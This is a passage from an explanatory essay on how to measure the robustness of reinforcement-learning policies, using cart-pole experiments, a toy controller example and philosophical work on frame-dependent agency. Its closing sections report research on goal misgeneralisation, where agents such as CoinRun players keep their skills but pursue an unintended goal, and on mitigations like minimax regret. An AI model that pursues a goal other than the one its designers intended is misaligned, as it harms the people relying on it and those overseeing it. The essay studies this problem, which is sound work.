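This measures relearning, not the robustness of a frozen policy. A fragile policy can do well if its learning algorithm is fast, because learning changes the policy's parameters after the environment changes. For example, retraining could make B succeed in a drift of 0.8, but only by replacing its original rule with a new one.

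A tester can measure both properties by saving a frozen copy of the policy just before the change. If the copy still balances the pole under the new gravity, the policy was robust to the change. If only the version that kept learning balances it, the success required retraining.

The robustness results for the piano-playing hands have a similar limitation. They are curves of return during training, and the disturbances appear to have been present throughout. One of the six disturbances altered the reward, which can affect learning but not the actions of a frozen policy. The curves therefore show how well each method learns in a disturbed environment.

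With that caveat, the comparison of methods is still useful. Under disturbed commands and rewards, the best performers were SAC, which has no special protection against either disturbance, and a method designed to resist disturbed actions. EPPO, developed for environments whose physics changes over time, did worst. In another test, on a piece for three hands, PPO's performance fell as Xu and colleagues combined more kinds of disturbance.

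### From simulation to a real cart-pole

Most of these experiments took place entirely in simulation, where even the changed environments follow the simulator's equations. Those equations omit features of real machines, such as worn gears and flexible parts. The experiments with a real cart-pole show how poorly a simulated robustness test can predict what happens on a real machine.

After their first swing-up controller broke a wheel, Xu and Tran added a filter that smooths the motor voltage. They then trained seven swing-up policies with different amounts of randomisation. For some policies they increased the range of the randomised parameters gradually, and for others they used the full range from the start. They tested each policy in 100 seven-second simulated runs at each of three disturbance levels. A run succeeded if the pendulum came within 15 degrees of upright at moderate speed,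 with the cart still on the track.

| Parameters varied in training | Range introduced | Normal return | Success, almost no disturbance | Success, moderate | Success, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first set) | – | −1,334 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| All, by 10% | Gradually | −1,331 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| All, by 10% | At once | −1,454 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Three motor parameters, by 5% | Gradually | −1,371 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
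| None (second set) | – | −1,341 | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Those three and hinge damping, by 10% | Gradually | −1,329 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Those three and hinge damping, by 10% | At once | −915 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The 0% in the third row may be an error, since the paper also gives an average time to success for those runs.)

The policy in the last row had the best return but never got the pendulum upright. Its return was also nearly the same at every level of disturbance, so it would have ranked as the most robust of the seven on a score based on the share of return kept. A pendulum that hangs straight down loses about 10 points per step, or 7,000 over a full run. The policy's return was −915, so its runs probably ended early, perhaps because the cart left the track.

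Only the policy in the fourth row worked on the real machine. It was also the only one that succeeded in every severe simulation, so the severe test identified the right policy. The milder tests did not, because six of the seven policies had perfect scores in them. One of the policies trained by varying every parameter over a gradually increasing range left the real pendulum swinging for 200 seconds without reaching the point where the balancing controller could take over.

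Even the successful policy did worse on the machine than in simulation. It reached the upright region in about two seconds in simulation, whereas the real system typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get the pendulum up and balanced. These times are not quite comparable, because the real system's time includes handing over to the balancing controller. The system coped with disturbances during the run. The balancing controller kept the pendulum upright after a gentle tap, and when another tap knocked it down, the swing-up policy brought it back up.

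This robust policy lost little performance in normal conditions. Its return was 2% to 3% lower than those of the two policies trained without randomisation, and it reached the upright region just as quickly. Training with a range that increased gradually to 10% caused no visible loss in performance. When the full range applied from the start, the return was about 9% lower in one case, and in the other the policy failed to learn the task. The loss in performance therefore depended on how training introduced the variation as well as on how much there was.

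### Seeds and tuning

A policy can do well in a test by luck. The training settings that Ou and colleagues released all use a single seed, and their tests ran 50 episodes per condition by default. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, a 50-episode test can easily give anything from 36% to 64%. DepRL's walking policy, for example, succeeded in 28%, 34% and 40% of episodes in three tests without added disturbance. Its apparent improvement under command noise, from 28% to 44%, may therefore be due to chance.

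Testing a policy over more episodes makes the estimate for that policy more precise, but does not show whether another training run would produce an equally good one. Chen and colleagues used five seeds, which is better than one but still few. If 40% of training runs produced a fragile policy, there would be about an 8% chance that none of five runs did.

Tuning on the test conditions is a less visible problem. For the walking robots, domain randomisation varied the same three quantities in training that the main test varied. The test went beyond the training range, but the method had the advantage of training on the right quantities. A user who did not know in advance that gravity or motor strength would change might have randomised something else. The pushes and random disturbances in the separate hopping tests are better evidence of robustness to unforeseen changes, because training did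 not include them.

Choosing a policy by its test results has a similar effect. Xu and Tran tried all of their trained swing-up policies on the real machine and found one that worked, which they describe as evidence from a limited set of experiments. It was also the only policy trained with its particular settings, because they could not change the settings of the program that produced it. It is therefore unclear whether the policy worked because of the choice of parameters, the smaller range, the gradual schedule or a lucky seed. To find out, they would have to train several new policies with the same settings and run all of them on the machine.

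## Who chooses the outcome and the range of conditions

Testers had to choose the outcome, the conditions and their weights before running any of these tests. A critic can therefore object that robustness is not a property of the policy alone, because another tester could judge the same runs differently.

The running example shows how different the verdicts can be. The drift is again equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and each controller keeps following its rule if a run continues past step ten.

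| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 of zero at step ten | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Within 1 of zero at step ten and at step 20 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Within 1 of zero at step ten, with no command larger than 3 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| First ten commands add up to between −11 and −9 | 100% | about 12% | 10% |

B and C both begin with a command of −5, so all their runs fail when the limit is 3. In the last row the outcome is proximal, and the ranking reverses because A is the only one that never varies its commands. The same runs of C are therefore perfectly robust for one outcome and fragile for another.

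### Reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a similar argument about agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that nobody can judge whether a system has this capacity without first making four choices, which together form a reference frame:

- where the agent ends and its environment begins;
- which causal variables to use in deciding whether the system is the source of its actions;
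- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal;
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

Someone has to choose the goal because every behaviour fits at least one goal. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C has that temperature as its goal. If the reward is zero whatever happens, every policy is optimal, so behaviour alone can never rule out that reward. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

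Robustness also depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. If the motor in the running example is part of the environment, a weak motor is a change in conditions, and C usually fails when the motor's strength varies. If the motor is part of the agent, a weak motor is damage to the agent, so a test of environmental changes varies only the drift, and C gets a perfect score. The boundary can even divide the policy, as in an example by Nan Jiang that Abel and colleagues cite, where the agent could be a whole neural network or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers counting as environment.

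The choice about adaptation explains some of the earlier disagreement over whether robust policies must adapt. A policy that always gives the same action for the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but fixed if only a change in the rule counts. For the three controllers, there are at least three possible standards:

| What counts as adaptive | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands differ when the drift differs | No | Yes | Yes |
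| Commands can differ at the same position | No | No | Yes |
| Commands can differ after the same history | No | No | No |

At position 2, for example, B always plays −1, while C plays −1 if it has measured no drift and −1.2 if it has measured a drift of 0.2. But C always responds the same way to the same history, so it counts as fixed under the strictest standard.

Once a tester has fixed the outcome, the range of conditions and the boundary, C's success rate is the same whether or not anyone calls C adaptive. Frame-dependence is therefore a more serious problem for the claim that robustness requires adaptation than for measurements of robustness. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave open how to define a frame mathematically and how to choose a good one.

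### How precisely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, focus on the choice of goal. They mainly criticise a 2024 measure by Matt MacDermott and others, which rates behaviour as directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict it by assuming the system is optimising for that goal. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese scores high for the goal of reaching it, while one that wanders at random scores low.

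Their objection is that "reaching the cheese" can mean many things. The mouse might want this piece or any piece, to eat it now or later, or just to stop being hungry. In general, a goal described by n statements is hard to tell apart from one described by the same n statements and one more. For example, A's first ten steps in still air fit the descriptions in both of the first two rows of the table of outcomes, but A then continues past zero and reaches −10 at step 20.

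Other agents add a further difficulty, because calculating optimal behaviour around them soon becomes intractable. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what it expects the first to do. A robustness test has a similar problem when its conditions include people or machines that may react differently to each policy.

Looking inside the system might settle the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, because it shows only that these classifiers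 could not identify the task from raw weights. Other methods might succeed, such as examining the networks' activity or testing them on new inputs.

They conclude more broadly that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They accept that such measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

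### Where the agent ends

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) derives the observer's role from physics. When a system pursues a goal, many starting states lead to a few final states, as when a self-driving car reaches the same car park from anywhere in a city. An observer can then learn little from the final state about where the system started. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the start cannot have disappeared and must have moved into something the observer is not tracking.

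Her example is the thought experiment Maxwell's demon. Gas fills two chambers connected by a small door. A demon opens the door for molecules coming from the right and shuts it for those coming from the left, until all the gas is on the left. An observer who considers only the gas could say that it is trying to contract, since it ends up on the left from any starting arrangement. But the demon's memory holds a record of where the molecules were. If the observer counts the demon and its memory as part of the system, the system still contains the information about its starting arrangement, so it has not converged.

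Similarly, Controller B almost erases the difference between starting positions of 10 and 11. But if the system includes a log of B's commands, the two runs are still easy to tell apart, because one log begins with −5 and the other with −5.5.

Samengo concludes that observers create agents by deciding what to include, but her examples show that observers can get this wrong. One successful trip doesn't show that a car drives itself. An observer first has to vary the starting point and the traffic. Similarly, if the demon doesn't work at weekends, an observer who believes that the gas tends to contract will make wrong predictions on Saturdays.

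### What experiments can settle

In his 1939 paper, Heider suggested a way to choose between descriptions of the same movement. A particle may be moving to the right, directly towards a point M, directly away from a point N, and at right angles to a line, all at the same time. To find out which of these it is really doing, one can move it somewhere else and see which way it goes.

The particle starts at (0, 0), with M at (10, 0), N at (−10, 0), and the line running vertically through M. All three descriptions predict movement to the right. From (0, 5), the particle will move right and down if it is heading for M, right and up if it is avoiding N, and straight to the right if it is approaching the line by the shortest route.

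The experimenter has to choose a displacement for which the descriptions make different predictions. If the experimenter had moved the particle to (5, 0), it would have gone right under all three descriptions. Controllers A and B both travel from 10 to about zero in still air, so a run from 10 doesn't distinguish moving ten units left from going to zero. A run from −10 does, because A ends at −20 and B at about −0.01.

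One can instead change the object that a description mentions. Heider quotes the psychologist Edwin Holt, who thought it inaccurate to say that a river flows towards the sea. It flows towards the next lower ground, which one can check by asking whether removing the sea would change the river's course.

Sometimes more than one description passes these tests. For example, a description of a gas as a whole and a description of its individual molecules may both still hold when conditions change. Heider compares this to a book whose letters could be read as either English or German sentences. But many other descriptions will have failed, so the choice among those that pass is much narrower than the objection suggests.

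MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give a modern version of this reply. They accept that agency is relative to the variables in a model, but argue that the right variables and experiments can show whether a system adapts. In their example, Mr Jones turns on a sprinkler to make his grass green. An experimenter can change what this action achieves, as with the mouse on the icy floor, by planting grass that needs less water, and see whether his behaviour changes. If the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may have it in one that includes walking round the garden.

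The remaining choices do not make a measurement subjective. A car's braking distance depends on its speed and the road surface, but anyone can measure it once these are fixed. Similarly, B succeeds for half of the drifts between −1 and 1 and for all drifts between −0.1 and 0.1. Two testers who report these figures don't disagree, because they measured success over different ranges. Such a measure can be a matter of fact even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right that it describes a relation between a system and a model.

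The choice of outcome and range of conditions depends on what the policy is for and whom its failures would harm, so an experiment can't settle it. For example, a test that ignores strain on a robot's joints may suit someone who rents the robot for a day but not its owner. Testers can also mislead readers by running A in many winds and then reporting only the range in which it succeeded. They can avoid this by stating the outcome, the range, the weights and the boundary before they see the results.

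### Outcomes that do not need the policy

An outcome can survive many changes in conditions without any help from the policy, as with the marble in the bowl. The online essay *The ground of optimization* notes that this has limits, since a ball rolls to the centre of a valley only if it starts inside a certain area. If a policy is running while the ball rolls, a measure based only on outcomes will attribute the ball's reliability to the policy.

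In a stranger example from Rajcic and Søgaard, a black hole replaces the mouse's cheese. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, so random movement is as good as the best strategy. Under the 2024 measure, a system cannot be directed at a result it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether this rule excludes the mouse depends on how one models the mouse's choices.

For robustness there is a more direct remedy, which is to replace the policy with one that does nothing, or with a different one, and see whether the outcome still occurs. Suppose the running example takes place in a valley that halves the position at each step before the command and the drift take effect:

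x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + u(t) + d.

The table gives success rates for drifts between −1 and 1, with an idle controller that always plays u = 0.

| Controller | Flat ground | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 5% | 50% |
| A | 10% | about 25% |
| B | 50% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 0% |

On flat ground, the idle controller succeeds only when a strong wind happens to blow the position to zero. In the valley it succeeds half the time, the same rate as B on flat ground, because the valley moves the position as B's commands did there. A succeeds 25% of the time in the valley, which is worse than the idle controller's 50%. C always fails in the valley because it responds to the valley's pull as if it were wind, pushes against it and ends at 5. Of the three, only B improves on the idle controller in both places.

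For systems that tend to improve by default, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* suggests a related comparison, which subtracts the average improvement over many starting conditions from the improvement in the run of interest. The difference shows whether the run was unusually good, but comparison with the idle controller gives a better estimate of the policy's contribution because the controller is run under the same conditions as the policy.

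The choice of replacement policy also matters. Gymnasium's cart-pole has no idle action because the agent must push left or right at every step, so a tester could use random pushes instead. Some outcomes occur under an idle policy but not under every policy. In the valley, for example, a controller that always pushed with a force of 5 would hold the position near 10 in still air. A controller there has to avoid preventing an outcome that would otherwise occur, whereas the mouse cannot avoid the black hole whatever it does.

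The test can also miss a real contribution. If a safety pilot takes over whenever an autopilot stops, the aircraft will land safely without the autopilot, but this does not show that the autopilot did nothing while it was in control. The result also depends on when the agent is replaced. If an agent pushes a ball over the rim of a valley and then lets it roll, replacing the agent will keep the ball out of the valley only if it is done before the push.

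### Robust pursuit of the wrong outcome

A policy can also reliably contribute to an outcome its designers did not want. Suppose a beacon marks the target in the running example and always stands at zero during training. B, which heads for zero, and a policy that heads for the beacon will behave the same in training. If the tester puts the beacon anywhere between −10 and 10, with no drift, B still finishes within 1 of zero every time, but within 1 of the beacon only about 10% of the time. These figures are reversed for the policy that heads for the beacon.

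Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate it experimentally in deep reinforcement learning agents. In their main experiment, agents played CoinRun, a video game in which a character passes enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program generated varied levels, but during training the coin was always at the far right. The agents were rewarded only for collecting it.

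The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way. The pattern was the same across ten random seeds. Their behaviour was therefore robust if the outcome measured is reaching the end of the level, but fragile if it is getting the coin. The reward was correct throughout, but in training it never depended on the difference between these two outcomes.

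An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even agents that had seen the coin only at the far right during training collected it somewhat more often than that, so the coin had a small influence on them.

The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level rather than simply running right. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, which was in effect a displacement test. All 114 times that an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The result also shows a danger in inferring goals from a system's internals. The training method uses a second component, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. In a typical run, its estimate was highest just before the wall, so someone who looked only at the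 critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

Three further experiments used mazes:

- **Cheese in a corner.** The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the corner.
- **Line or gem.** The agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way.
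- **Keys and chests.** The agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

The training reward does not determine whether the line or the gem is the right choice. Whether the 89% counts as a failure depends on whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Rewarding the agent correctly every time does not remove the ambiguity if no training case distinguishes the goals.

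More varied training helps if it includes cases where the reward is away from its usual place. CoinRun's levels already varied in layout, which taught the agents to get past obstacles but not to seek the coin. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often, and raising the percentage helped further. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

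Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few rare cases in training may not be enough to teach the intended goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return could therefore produce this policy, which would fail badly if the cheese were elsewhere in most levels.

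They propose minimising the largest regret instead. In their main theorem the policy observes the whole level, so a single policy could be optimal in every level and have no regret. If training reduces the largest regret to 0.01, the policy's return is within 0.01 of the best possible return in every level, even rare ones. Maximising the worst return does not give the same protection, because a single maze with no route to the cheese would give every policy the same worst return.

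The experiments used three small maze tasks and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. Agents trained with ordinary domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in two tasks and 1% in the third. The regret-based methods searched for levels where the agent's return fell far short of the best possible and trained it on those more often. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods produced agents that pursued the intended goal when the share was 1%.

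The best version succeeded in every task at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%, but it used the exact best return for each level, which trainers rarely know. When the same method estimated that return from experience, it did worse than domain randomisation on keys and chests. The method also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels, so somebody must still decide what the agent should do there.

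In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured which objects agents pursue when their training examples don't determine the choice. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in turn. They then tested each agent's choice between two objects, running all 276 pairs of 24 objects 100 times each.

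For each agent, they gave every object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence against the view that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation, since an arbitrary description would not predict new choices so well. However, the researchers chose the list of objects, so the scores cannot measure a preference for anything not on it.

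Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, whereas the agent that chose between the gem and the line had followed colour. The feature an agent learns to pursue therefore seems to depend on the details of the task and the training. After training on a second goal, agents still tended to pursue features of the first, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably. A tester who knows only an agent's last training goal may therefore fail to test for another outcome that the agent still pursues.
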